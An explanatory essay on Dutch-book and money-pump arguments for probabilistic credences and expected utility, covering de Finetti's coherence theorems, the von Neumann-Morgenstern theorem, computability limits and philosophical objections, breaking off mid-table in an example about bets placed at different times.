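# Utility functions, Dutch-book arguments and the limits of computation

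## The basic ideas of bets, expectations and computation

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one, each at a price that seems fair to it, but that together lose it money in every possible outcome. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent is anything that has beliefs and makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program. Since the 1920s, philosophers, statisticians and economists have used the threat of such losses to argue that a rational agent's beliefs must behave like probabilities, and that it must choose as though it had a number for how good each outcome is. The argument assumes little, since nobody wants to lose money for nothing. But checking whether a large set of beliefs allows a Dutch book can take more calculation than any person or machine could carry out, and it is not obvious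 what the argument implies an agent should do when it cannot complete the check.

### Credences, prices and sure losses

An agent's credence in a statement is its degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Somebody with a credence of 0.5 in rain today thinks rain is as likely as not. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The agent's fair price for the ticket is the price at which it would either buy or sell, and on the usual assumption this equals its credence, so 50 cents. A bet on a statement with stake S and price qS gains the buyer S − qS if the statement is true and costs the buyer qS if it is false. For an agent whose credence is q, the expected gain from buying is q(S − qS) − (1 − q)qS, which is zero, so the agent considers neither side of the bet better than the other.

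The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made this willingness to take either side part of the definition. In *On the Probability Concept* (De Finetti, 1933), a man who sets his price for an event at 0.30 will pay 3 lire for a promise of 10 if the event occurs, and will just as readily sell that promise for 3, at any scale. The bookmaker is an imagined opponent who exploits this willingness. He chooses the bets and the side that the agent takes, always at the agent's prices, and needs no special knowledge of the weather.

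Peterson's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a nearly minimal example of a Dutch book. An agent has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it will not. The agent therefore pays 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent spends $1.10 to receive $1 and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

De Finetti's example, a contest that can end in a win, a draw or a defeat, shows that prices can be too low or too high. At prices of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, the opponent buys a 100-lire ticket on each outcome, paying 90 lire, and is certain to collect 100. At 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, he sells the same three tickets for 110 lire and pays out 100. He has no guaranteed profit only when the prices add up to 1. De Finetti called credences coherent when no Dutch book exists against them. By the Dutch book theorem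 and its converse, the coherent credences are those that obey the rules of probability, provided the bets that count are specified carefully. Under these rules, no credence is below 0, a certainty has credence 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible statements is true is the sum of their separate credences.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes clear, the sure loss is conditional on the parties placing and settling the bets, and an incoherent agent may never meet anyone who offers them. Nobody knows where the name "Dutch book" comes from. Peterson mentions horse racing, Dutch auctions, the English habit of using "Dutch" as an insult, and a gangster with that nickname.

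A money pump is the trading counterpart of a Dutch book. It is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to a cherry, an apple to a banana, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent to swap any item for one it prefers. If it starts with a cherry, it will trade for a banana, then an apple, then a cherry again, and lose three cents. An agent is exploitable if it is open to a Dutch book or a money pump.

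### From money to utility

An agent can also price bets on quantities that take more than two values. Suppose a ticket pays $1 for every goal in a match, and an agent has credences of 0.2 in no goals, 0.5 in one and 0.3 in two. Weighting each payment by its credence gives a fair price of (0.2 × $0) + (0.5 × $1) + (0.3 × $2) = $1.10. This weighted average is the agent's expectation of the quantity. A credence is the expectation of a quantity that is 1 if a statement is true and 0 if it is false.

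Money is a poor measure of what people care about, though. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper should not. The expectation is 10,000 ducats for both, but gaining or losing a ducat matters very differently to each of them. Decision theorists therefore replace money with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. These numbers need not reflect selfish tastes, since an agent may assign a higher utility to giving its money away than to spending it on dinners.

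The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the person should take the umbrella.

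If the utilities are instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the outcomes keep the same order. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore matter as well as their order, and anyone who uses a utility function needs to explain what those sizes mean.

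We can assign values to either worlds or events. A world settles every question, whereas an event (or proposition) settles only some. "Wet", for example, is an event compatible with countless different histories of the universe. We can give each complete world a utility and calculate an event's value by averaging over the worlds in which it happens. Or we can start with the values of events and never assume that complete worlds exist. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) defends this second approach. The choice makes no difference in the umbrella example, but it matters once the agent has to compute its values.

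### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of where utilities come from. They began with an agent's preferences among gambles, which give each outcome a known probability (for example, a 0.6 chance of being wet and a 0.4 chance of being dry and free). They then required those preferences to meet certain conditions, which textbooks usually count as four.

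Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent considers tea at least as good as coffee and coffee at least as good as water, it also considers tea at least as good as water. The agent with the fruit violates transitivity.

Independence is a condition on preferences between mixtures of gambles. Suppose the agent likes gamble Q at least as much as gamble P. Now suppose a coin, fair or biased, is tossed, and the agent gets a third gamble R if it lands tails. The agent must then like "Q on heads, R on tails" at least as much as "P on heads, R on tails", because the agent gets R on tails in both cases, so that branch should make no difference.

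Continuity excludes infinite differences in value. If P is worse than Q and Q is worse than R, then some mixture of P and R with enough weight on P is no better than Q, and some mixture with enough weight on R is no worse than Q. A person violates this condition if they would refuse every gamble between death and gaining a dollar, however small the chance of death.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes Q at least as well as P exactly when the expected utility of Q is at least that of P. The proof, which Lopez-Wild sketches in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, also shows what the numbers mean. If we assign utility 0 to a bad gamble and 1 to a good one, the utility of anything in between is the unique probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having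 that thing for certain and a gamble with chance p of the good option and 1 − p of the bad one.

This explains the choice about the umbrella. On the first set of numbers, being dry but carrying an umbrella is halfway between getting wet and being dry with nothing to carry, so the walker would give it up for a gamble between those two only if the chance of being dry were at least one half. On the second set it is a third of the way up, so a chance of one third is enough. Leaving the umbrella at home gives a 0.4 chance of staying dry, so the first walker takes the umbrella and the second leaves it. The choice of 0 and 1 as end points is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change any preferences, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change how warm it is.

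The theorem establishes only that two descriptions of the same preferences are equivalent. It does not concern exploitation, and involves no bookmaker, trade or loss. Concluding that a rational agent maximises expected utility requires a separate argument that a rational agent satisfies the four conditions. Some philosophers find the conditions intuitively rational. Others appeal to money pumps, which do involve exploitation.

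The theorem also does not settle whether the agent calculates anything. Lopez-Wild cites the philosopher James Joyce for the view that it need not, because expected utility theory requires only that an outsider who knew the agent's preferences could represent them in this way. Other writers take utilities to be real features of a mind that guide its choices, so on their view it is fair to ask whether a mind could do the calculations.

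### What a program can compute

A program is a finite list of exact instructions for a machine. The theory of computability sets no limit on the time or memory the machine uses, provided that it finishes. A real number such as the square root of 2 has an endless decimal expansion, so no program can print all of it and stop. But a program can take a margin of error as input and print a fraction that is within that margin of the number. For example, to find the square root of 2 to within a thousandth, a program can check that 1.414 squared is just below 2 and 1.415 squared is above it, then print 1.414 and halt. A real number is computable if some program can do this for every margin, however small.

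The definition for functions is the same, except that the program also receives an input, which it can read to whatever accuracy it needs. To square a number between 0 and 10 to within 0.01, the program only needs the number to within 0.0004, because an error of that size shifts the square by at most slightly more than 0.008. Demski applies this definition to utility functions on worlds, where a world is described by an infinite string of true-or-false answers, one for each basic question about it. A utility function is computable if some program, given any such string and any margin of error, prints a fraction within that margin of the world's utility and halts.

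Lopez-Wild calls an agent computable when both its probabilities and its utilities are computable functions, and argues that people, animals and existing algorithms are very probably all computable agents. This assumption limits what an agent can do, even though it seems modest, because no program can perform certain well-defined tasks. The most important of these for Dutch books is deciding whether an arbitrary sentence of logic is a logical truth, which no program can do correctly in every case.

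Computability ignores how long a program takes, but an answer that arrives too late is of no use to someone placing a bet. Complexity theory takes time into account by counting steps. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. A function is efficiently computable if a polynomial-time program computes it. Programs whose step count multiplies each time n grows by one, such as those that need 2ⁿ steps, do not run in polynomial time. The times below assume a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

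| Input size n | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 900 | about 1.07 billion | about a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

The same machine needs a hundred-thousandth of a second for the 10,000 steps in the bottom row. Numbers like those in the third column come up naturally with bets. A hundred statements, each true or false, allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a bookmaker who tested a set of bets one combination at a time would never finish. The line between efficient and inefficient programs is rough. A program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is too slow to use in practice, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps is fast when n is 10.

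### How the subject developed

The English philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability could have a book made against him. Scholars still argue about what he meant to prove by it. De Finetti reached the same idea independently and published it from 1930 onwards. Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability* largely credits de Finetti's 1935 Paris lectures, printed in 1937, with making degrees of belief respectable among statisticians, because the lectures connected them with observed frequencies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's treatment of utility, published in the 1940s, covers only gambles with known chances. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a theorem for cases such as elections, where the chances are not given and the agent's probabilities, like its utilities, must be derived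 from its preferences.

None of this work limited the agent's powers of calculation. Herbert Simon's research on bounded rationality did, and its agents settle for an option that is good enough. The more specific question of what a program could achieve came later. Lopez-Wild knew of no systematic discussion of computability in philosophers' work on decision theory before his own. Logical induction, a 2016 scheme for pricing bets on mathematical statements, came from outside that literature. It replaced the all-knowing bookmaker with one who must compute his bets efficiently.

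Three questions remain in dispute. The first is whether exploitability shows irrationality at all, since an agent can decline to bet. The second, among those who think it does, is whether a utility function defined on complete worlds has to be computable, or only the expectations that the agent revises as it goes along. The third is how much computing is enough. A flaw in an agent's prices may be harmless if a bookmaker would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps to find it, and even a flaw that the agent could find and fix may cost more to fix than the agent would ever lose from it.

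## The view that avoiding sure loss requires probabilities and utilities

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, sets out three premises that lead from the possibility of a sure loss to the conclusion that rational credences are probabilities. The first is that an agent ought to pay the fair price its credence sets for each ticket, and the sum of those prices for a package of tickets. The second is a theorem that, at these prices, credences lead to a sure loss if and only if they break the rules of probability. The third is a norm that an agent is irrational if it makes choices that guarantee a loss it could have avoided. We start with the theorem, which nobody disputes.

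### The Dutch book theorem, rule by rule

For each rule that an agent might break, the proof shows how a bookmaker can choose bets that guarantee the agent a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through these bets using tickets that pay $1. Larger stakes only multiply the losses.

Suppose the agent has a negative credence in some statement, say −0.1. Its price for the ticket is then minus 10 cents, so it will pay the bookmaker 10 cents to take the ticket and will owe the bookmaker $1 if the statement is true. The agent therefore loses $1.10 if the statement is true and 10 cents if it is false.

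Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in something certain, such as "it will rain or it won't". The bookmaker buys the ticket from the agent for 90 cents and collects $1. If the credence is 1.1, he sells the agent the ticket for $1.10 and pays out $1.

The argument for additivity uses three tickets. Let H₁ and H₂ be incompatible statements, such as "the home team wins" and "the match is a draw". The agent has credence q₁ in H₁, q₂ in H₂ and q₁₂ in "H₁ or H₂". If q₁₂ is less than q₁ + q₂, the bookmaker sells the agent one ticket on H₁ and one on H₂, and buys a ticket on "H₁ or H₂" from the agent.

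| What happens | Agent collects on the two tickets it bought | Agent pays out on the ticket it sold | Agent's overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ is true | $1 | $1 | q₁₂ − q₁ − q₂ |
| H₂ is true | $1 | $1 | q₁₂ − q₁ − q₂ |
| Neither is true | $0 | $0 | q₁₂ − q₁ − q₂ |

The payouts cancel in every row, leaving only the difference in prices, which is negative. With credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the agent spends 70 cents, receives 60 and loses 10 cents however the match ends. If q₁₂ is greater than q₁ + q₂, the bookmaker takes the other side of all three bets.

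An agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain breaks one of these rules. Additivity requires it to have a credence of 1.2 in "rain or no rain", but the rule for certainties requires a credence of 1. The bookmaker needs only two tickets here, one on rain and one on no rain. The agent pays $1.20 for the pair and receives $1 whether or not it rains.

De Finetti also proved the theorem for all the rules at once, and the M-Phi post presents his proof as geometry. We can plot the agent's credences in rain and no rain as the point (0.6, 0.6), the world where it rains as (1, 0), and the world where it doesn't as (0, 1). The coherent credences are the points on the straight line between the two worlds, since each is a weighted average of them. With more statements, the line becomes a solid shape with the worlds at its corners. Incoherent credences lie outside the shape, and the bookmaker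 can work out what to sell from the direction that leads from the nearest coherent point to the agent's credences. The nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), which is lower by 0.1 on both axes, so he sells equal numbers of the two tickets.

The argument can also be made without a bookmaker, which matters to anyone who suspects that it is really about gambling. An agent's credences can be scored by squaring the distance of each one from the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one) and adding up the results. If it rains, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while credences of 0.5 in each have an error of 0.50. The figures are the same if it stays dry, so the agent could have been more accurate in every world. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2013), in *Infinite Previsions and Finitely Additive Expectations*, explain that de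 Finetti defined coherence both by bets and by squared error, and that the two definitions are equivalent.

### Why the argument needs the converse

The Dutch book theorem gives agents a reason to obey the rules of probability only if obeying them avoids a sure loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse theorem in 1955: if an agent's betting prices obey the rules, no set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss.

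Each bet at its fair price has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own credences. If those credences are probabilities, the expected gain from a finite package of such bets is the sum of the bets' expected gains, so it is also zero. A package that lost money in every world would have a negative expected gain, so no such package is possible.

Both theorems depend on careful wording. The Stanford article describes an agent that has credence 1 in every logical truth but is not quite certain that nothing is both red and green all over. Betting on that doubt can guarantee the agent a loss, even though it obeys the rules as textbooks often state them. We can fix this by extending the rule for certainties to all necessary truths, but an agent that knows it is raining and has a credence of only 0.9 in rain is still, in one sense, sure to lose. To exclude this case, we can count only losses that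 do not depend on contingent facts such as the weather. Lehman and Kemeny also limit the bookmaker to a finite number of bets, because some agents that obey the three rules would lose to an infinite series.

### Prices for quantities

De Finetti applied the same argument to quantities that can take many values, which is the version that matters for utility. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, give his definition. The agent sets a price P(X) for each quantity X. The bookmaker chooses any finite number of quantities X₁, …, Xₙ and an amount β for each, which is positive if the agent buys and negative if it sells. The prices are incoherent if, for some choice of quantities and amounts, there is a positive number ε such that

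β₁[X₁ − P(X₁)] + … + βₙ[Xₙ − P(Xₙ)] < −ε

in every world. The left-hand side is the agent's total gain, so the condition is that it must lose more than ε.

The ε matters only when there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose a ticket pays 1/n dollars, where n is an unknown positive whole number, and the agent gives the ticket away for nothing. The agent loses money whatever n is, but for any positive ε, the loss could be smaller than ε. Its price of zero is therefore coherent under de Finetti's definition.

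*Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models* (2012) gives de Finetti's conditions for coherent prices on quantities that have upper and lower limits. If an agent has a price for every such quantity, its prices avoid sure loss exactly when they are linear and each price lies between the lowest and highest values its quantity could take. Linear means that P(aX + bY) = aP(X) + bP(Y) for any numbers a and b.

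Suppose someone is about to roll two dice, which may be loaded. X is the number on the red die and Y is the number on the blue one, and tickets pay $1 per spot. The agent's prices are $3 for X, $4 for Y and $8 for X + Y. The bookmaker buys the tickets on the separate dice from the agent for $7 and sells the agent the ticket on the total for $8. If the dice show 2 and 5, the agent collects $7 on the total and pays out $2 and $5 on the separate dice. These payments cancel whatever the dice show, so the agent always loses the $1 difference between the prices. If the agent's price for the total had been $6, the bookmaker would have made the opposite trades and also won $1.

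An agent that breaks the range condition is even easier to exploit. A ticket on one die pays at most $6, so an agent that buys it for $7 loses at least $1.

Prices that meet the two conditions also rule out a Dutch book. Take any finite set of bets and call the agent's total gain G. The range condition fixes the price of a guaranteed dollar at a dollar, so by linearity the price of each bet β[X − P(X)] is βP(X) − βP(X) = 0, and the price of their sum, G, is also zero. If the bets were a Dutch book, G would be below −ε in every world, and the range condition would require its price to be −ε or lower. But its price is zero, so the bets cannot be a Dutch book.

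The rules for credences are a special case, since a credence in a statement is the price of a quantity that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If H₁ and H₂ are incompatible, the quantity for "H₁ or H₂" is the sum of the quantities for H₁ and H₂, so linearity implies additivity. The range condition implies that no credence is negative and that certainties have credence 1.

An agent's expectations are exploitable if a bookmaker can combine trades at the agent's quoted prices so that the payments cancel but the agent loses money on the prices. The agent only has to quote prices for the quantities it has thought about. It need not list the possible worlds or assign probabilities to them.

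An agent that has priced only a few quantities often has some freedom in pricing the next one. Suppose its only price so far is 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the red die shows a 6, and it must now price a ticket that pays $1 if the red die shows any even number. The second ticket pays whenever the first one does and never pays more than $1, so the coherent prices for it are exactly those from 20 cents to $1. De Finetti proved that there is always such an interval, though it is sometimes a single point. Schervish and colleagues call this result the fundamental theorem of prevision, where "prevision" is de Finetti's word for a fair price.

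If an agent's utilities have no upper limit, avoiding sure loss does not by itself tie its valuations to expected utility. Suppose a ticket pays $1 for each toss of a fair coin, up to and including the first heads. Its expected payoff is $2. If the agent will sell the ticket for $1.90, the bookmaker can buy it and sell the agent a version that pays the same amount but only if heads comes within ten tosses. Given the agent's credences in the first ten outcomes, it will pay about $1.99 for this version. The full ticket always pays at least as much, so the agent is sure to lose at least about 9 cents. But as Schervish and colleagues point out for a quantity with these odds, every price above $2 is coherent. An agent that pays $4 for the ticket may still come out ahead if the run is long enough, and the bookmaker cannot cover himself against every long run with a finite number of bets. If the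 ticket instead pays $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 for heads on the second, $8 on the third and so on, Schervish and colleagues show that no finite price is coherent. The agent must be willing to buy the ticket at any finite price and must refuse every finite offer for it.

### Utility as the thing being priced

Coherent prices reveal an agent's credences only if the currency is worth the same in every world. Suppose an agent will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose also that a euro will be worth $2 if it rains and $1 if it doesn't. The agent then values a guaranteed euro at $1.50 and a euro paid only if it rains at $1. So it will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but about 67 euro cents for one that pays €1 if it rains. Neither set of prices allows a Dutch book. Schervish and colleagues use a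 similar example with three possible exchange rates to show that prices depend on the unit of payment.

The value of a dollar can vary in the same way, since a dollar matters more to someone in a world where they are poor. Defenders of the argument therefore imagine tickets that pay in utility. An act yields some amount of utility in each world, so its utility is a quantity, and the agent's valuation of the act is a price for that quantity. The theorem about quantities thus becomes an argument for expected utility.

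In the first set of numbers in the umbrella example, leaving the umbrella at home has utility 10 if the weather is dry and 0 if it rains. This act has the same payoff as ten tickets that each yield one unit of utility in dry weather. The agent's credence in dry weather is 0.4, so it values the ten tickets at 4 units. If it valued the act at 5 units, a bookmaker who could trade in utility would sell it the act for 5 and buy the ten tickets from it for 4, and the agent would be certain to lose one unit. To avoid such losses, an agent has to value every act at its expected utility.

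But the calculation begins with the number 10, which the agent got from a utility function it already had. Linear prices determine how an agent combines utilities. To show that a rational agent must have a utility function at all, defenders of the argument turn to the agent's preferences.

### Money pumps for preferences

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem provides a utility function for any agent whose preferences satisfy its four conditions, so what remains is to show that violating them costs the agent money. The best-known violation is a cycle like that of the agent with the fruit, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the agent starts with A and would pay up to $5 to swap it for C, $3 to swap that for B and $1 to get A back, a round can cost it $9. The fees can differ, as they do here, as long as the agent will pay some amount for each swap.

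An agent that foresees the later swaps could refuse the first one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book that defends each of the conditions for expected utility with arguments of this type, includes a pump that works even on an agent that knows every offer in advance. The agent has the same cyclic preferences. At the first stage, it can take A minus a cent and stop, or go on. At the second, it can take B and stop, or go on. At the last, it must choose between C and A.

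The agent reasons backwards from the last stage, where it would choose C because it prefers C to A. At the second stage, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. That makes the first stage a choice between B and A minus a cent, and the agent takes A minus a cent. Its foresight loses it a cent, because it could have had A by going on twice and then choosing A.

The argument for completeness requires a different money pump. Suppose an agent cannot rank a painting against a bundle of old letters. It prefers neither, but it isn't indifferent, because adding a dollar to the painting wouldn't make it prefer the painting. The agent starts with the painting and a dollar, swaps them for the letters, and later swaps the letters for the painting. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a dollar. Gustafsson's case for completeness relies on a pump like this.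 Other philosophers dispute the result because the agent's preferences permit each swap but do not require it.

For independence, suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Many people say they have preferences like these. The agent holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It pays $1 to exchange this ticket for one that gives a 90% chance of $5 million on heads, because that amounts to a 45% chance of $5 million before the toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent now prefers $1 million for certain to its 90% chance of $5 million, so it pays another $1 to change back and has spent $2 to end up with its original prize. If the coin lands tails, it wins nothing, as it would have with the original ticket, and has lost $1.

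This agent also loses money if it looks ahead. Suppose it can choose between the two prizes if the coin lands heads. It foresees that it would then take the $1 million, so waiting gives it a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays the bookmaker $1 to commit it to the riskier prize now. It could have had that prize without paying the $1 by waiting and then choosing it.

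The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general case in his essay "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities", which uses cyclic preferences and a pump against independence like the first one above. He also considers a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who spends $3 million on a treatment that saves one life but refuses to spend $1 million on equipment that would save two. Switching the money would save one more life and leave $2 million over. To avoid this kind of waste, the administrator has to trade money against lives at a consistent rate, and a utility function supplies such rates for everything the agent cares about. An agent whose choices fit no utility function can therefore do worse by its own standards even when it has no opponent, which helps to explain why the argument appeals to people who have no interest in bookmakers.

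### What the proofs leave open

The theorems take the agent's prices as given, so the philosophical argument depends mostly on how credences are connected to prices. The earlier calculation that a bet at the agent's credence has an expected gain of zero used q as the weight for the statement being true and 1 − q as the weight for its being false. But an agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has no credence of 0.4 to use as the second weight. If it weights the results by the credences it actually has, paying 60 cents for the rain ticket has an expected gain of 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.6 × $0.60, or minus 12 cents, so it should refuse the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Brian Hedden with noticing that the standard premise about prices assumes that the two credences add up to 1, which is a good part of what the argument is meant to prove.

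The argument also seems to assume that the agent wants money and is willing to bet. Schwarz tries to avoid this assumption in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*. For any agent with incoherent credences, he imagines another with the same credences who cares only about the money it will make on the deal in front of it. This imaginary agent accepts the bookmaker's deals and is certain to lose money. Its desires are strange but not irrational, and it always maximises expected utility, so its credences must be irrational. Since whether beliefs are rational does not depend on what the believer wants, the original agent's credences are irrational too, even if it never bets.

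This is probably the best way to separate the conclusion about belief from the story about gambling, but Schwarz himself identifies a weak point. He has to make the imaginary agent care about one deal at a time, because an agent that cared about its total winnings might refuse the last bet in the book. But then it is not clear why an overall loss, which the agent doesn't care about, shows that it has done anything irrational.

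Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, isolates the assumption behind this difficulty. Write V for the value that an agent places on a bet, and take incompatible statements p and q. The proof of additivity needs two equalities:

V(bet on p) + V(bet on q) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "p or q").

Armendt thinks the second equality is secure. Holding both bets is the same as holding the bet on "p or q", since they pay the same amount in every case, so an agent that values them differently gives two values to the same thing. He calls this divided-mind inconsistency. On his reading, which follows Ramsey, this inconsistency is the real flaw and the bookmaker vividly illustrates it, so it doesn't matter that such bookmakers are rare.

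The first equality need not hold, because the value of a combination can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In Armendt's example, you have $2, the bus costs $1 and a cab costs $6. You would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a 6, because if you lose you can still take the bus. You would take the same bet on a 5. But you would not take both bets, because if you lost them you would have to walk home. You give the pair the same price however the bookmaker describes it, so the bookmaker cannot trap you into a sure loss. The philosopher Frederic Schick had made this objection to Dutch books in 1986.

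Armendt has two replies. First, dollars leave out much of what matters in the example, such as the walk home, so we should restate the stakes in terms of everything the agent values. Second, an agent that still objects that two losses together are worse than the sum of the separate losses should already have objected to doubling the stake on a single bet. The argument assumes from the start that an agent's betting rate does not change with the size of the stake, because how strongly you believe something should not depend on how much you could win or lose. So the agent is rejecting that earlier assumption. The second reply is persuasive against an agent that values the pair at less than the sum of its parts. Armendt admits that it does not work in the other direction, against someone who will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks.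 He answers only that such cases do not seem common enough to undermine the illustration.

Utility theory may not justify the assumption that values add up. Ramsey, Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey each proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent them with a probability function and a utility function, and expected utilities are additive. But Armendt argues that the conditions themselves may assume additivity. Jeffrey said of one of his that "the axiom is there because we need it". Savage's theory relies on a condition much like independence, and a critic who doubts that values always add up has no reason to accept that condition.

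Money pumps were supposed to justify conditions of this kind, and Schick's objection applies to them as well. The pump against cyclic preferences works only if the agent pays for the third swap as if it had not already paid for two. An agent that lets its earlier payments affect the value of the next swap can stop before it completes the cycle. Gustafsson's pump for agents with foresight avoids repeated payments, but it still requires the agent to judge each choice only by what lies ahead. Armendt thinks the theorems about preferences and the betting argument support each other. The theorems show that the theory is general, and the betting argument gives a reason to interpret one of the resulting functions as the agent's degrees of belief. He does not claim that either could persuade someone who rejects additivity from the start.

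## The view that exploitable preferences need not be irrational

The theorems prove that a bookmaker could take money from certain agents, but not that anyone ever will, or that an agent open to such losses has made a mistake. Some critics also argue that an agent could avoid every sure loss without having a utility function.

### Losses that nobody collects

Few people will ever meet someone who knows their credences and wants to exploit them. An agent that does meet such a person can decline to bet, or can lose once and then refuse to deal with them again. The bet may also change the agent's credences. Schwarz mentions an agent with some credence that it will buy no bets today. Buying a bet on that statement would make the statement false and the bet worthless, so the agent's earlier credence is a poor guide to what it should pay.

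One answer is that the agent may meet many exploiters, each of whom exploits it once. An agent that learns to avoid all of them will behave more and more like a coherent one. But this makes the argument depend on how common exploiters are. Most defenders instead treat the sure loss as a sign of an inconsistency that exists whether or not anybody bets. Armendt, for example, says the agent is inconsistent because it gives two values to the same thing. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that the loss is only a sign, but thinks it is a mistake to locate the inconsistency in how agents value bets.

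Ramsey and de Finetti defined degrees of belief by preferences between bets, so for them inconsistent beliefs were inconsistent preferences. Christensen asks us to imagine agents that have beliefs but no preferences. Some of them think rain is more likely than "rain or snow". Something is surely wrong with their beliefs, and it cannot be that they value bets inconsistently, because they don't value anything.

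He also argues that the definition undermines itself. Someone who strongly believes that it will rain will usually want a ticket that pays if it rains, and will usually also strongly believe that it will rain or snow. We might say that both connections are part of having the first belief. But telling people to obey the rules of probability is pointless unless the connection between the two beliefs sometimes fails. If it can fail, the connection between belief and preference can presumably fail too, and then we cannot define belief by preference.

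Christensen replaces the definition with the proposal that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair. A credence of 2/3 in rain sanctions risking $200 to win $100 if it rains. The agent need not accept the bet, since it may dislike risk or need the $200 for rent. The argument then has three steps. First, an agent's credences sanction certain odds. Second, if someone can work out from those odds alone how to inflict a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds. Third, if one set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, something is wrong with the beliefs.

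The first step is the doubtful one, because Hedden's objection applies here too. An agent whose credences in rain and no rain don't add up to 1 may expect to lose by betting at them, and it is then unclear why those credences should sanction the matching odds. Christensen considers a related worry, that the link between credences and odds comes from expected utility theory, which already assumes that credences are probabilities. He answers that someone who had never heard of the rules of probability could still find the link natural. That is plausible for a single bet, and he does not claim to have a conclusive proof. His argument shows that several intuitions about belief and fairness fit together. This is less than de Finetti wanted, but the argument does not require a bookmaker.

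### Which sure losses are signs of inconsistency

Some sensible agents also face sure losses, so a defender of Dutch-book arguments who treats such losses as signs of irrationality has to say which ones count. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Charlotte, whose credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75. Her credence that she has this credence is only 0.8. A bookmaker who knows both figures can pay her 80p for a ticket that pays him £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. She is bound to lose 20p, but her only failing is that she doesn't know her own mind perfectly.

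Mahtani borrows a test from logic, where a set of statements is inconsistent if they cannot all be true however we interpret their non-logical words. We keep the meanings of "all" and "not" fixed, but "whales" could mean pencils. By analogy, an agent's credences are incoherent only if it would accept a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation. Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He fails the test because he pays a total of £1.10 for a ticket on each statement and gets back £1, whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean. Charlotte passes because, if "credence" meant something slightly different, the statement she bet on would be false and she would keep the 80p.

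The test matters more for bets placed at different times. Delia's credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.7. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10pm she will be drunk and her credence will have risen irrationally to 0.9, and she would not trust that later opinion. A bookmaker offers her three bets, each at a price that is fair by her credences at the time.

| Bet | Delia's gain if her 10pm credence is 0.9 | Delia's gain otherwise |
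|---|---|---|
| She pays 4p for a ticket that pays 20p if her 10pm credence is 0.9 | 16p | −4p |
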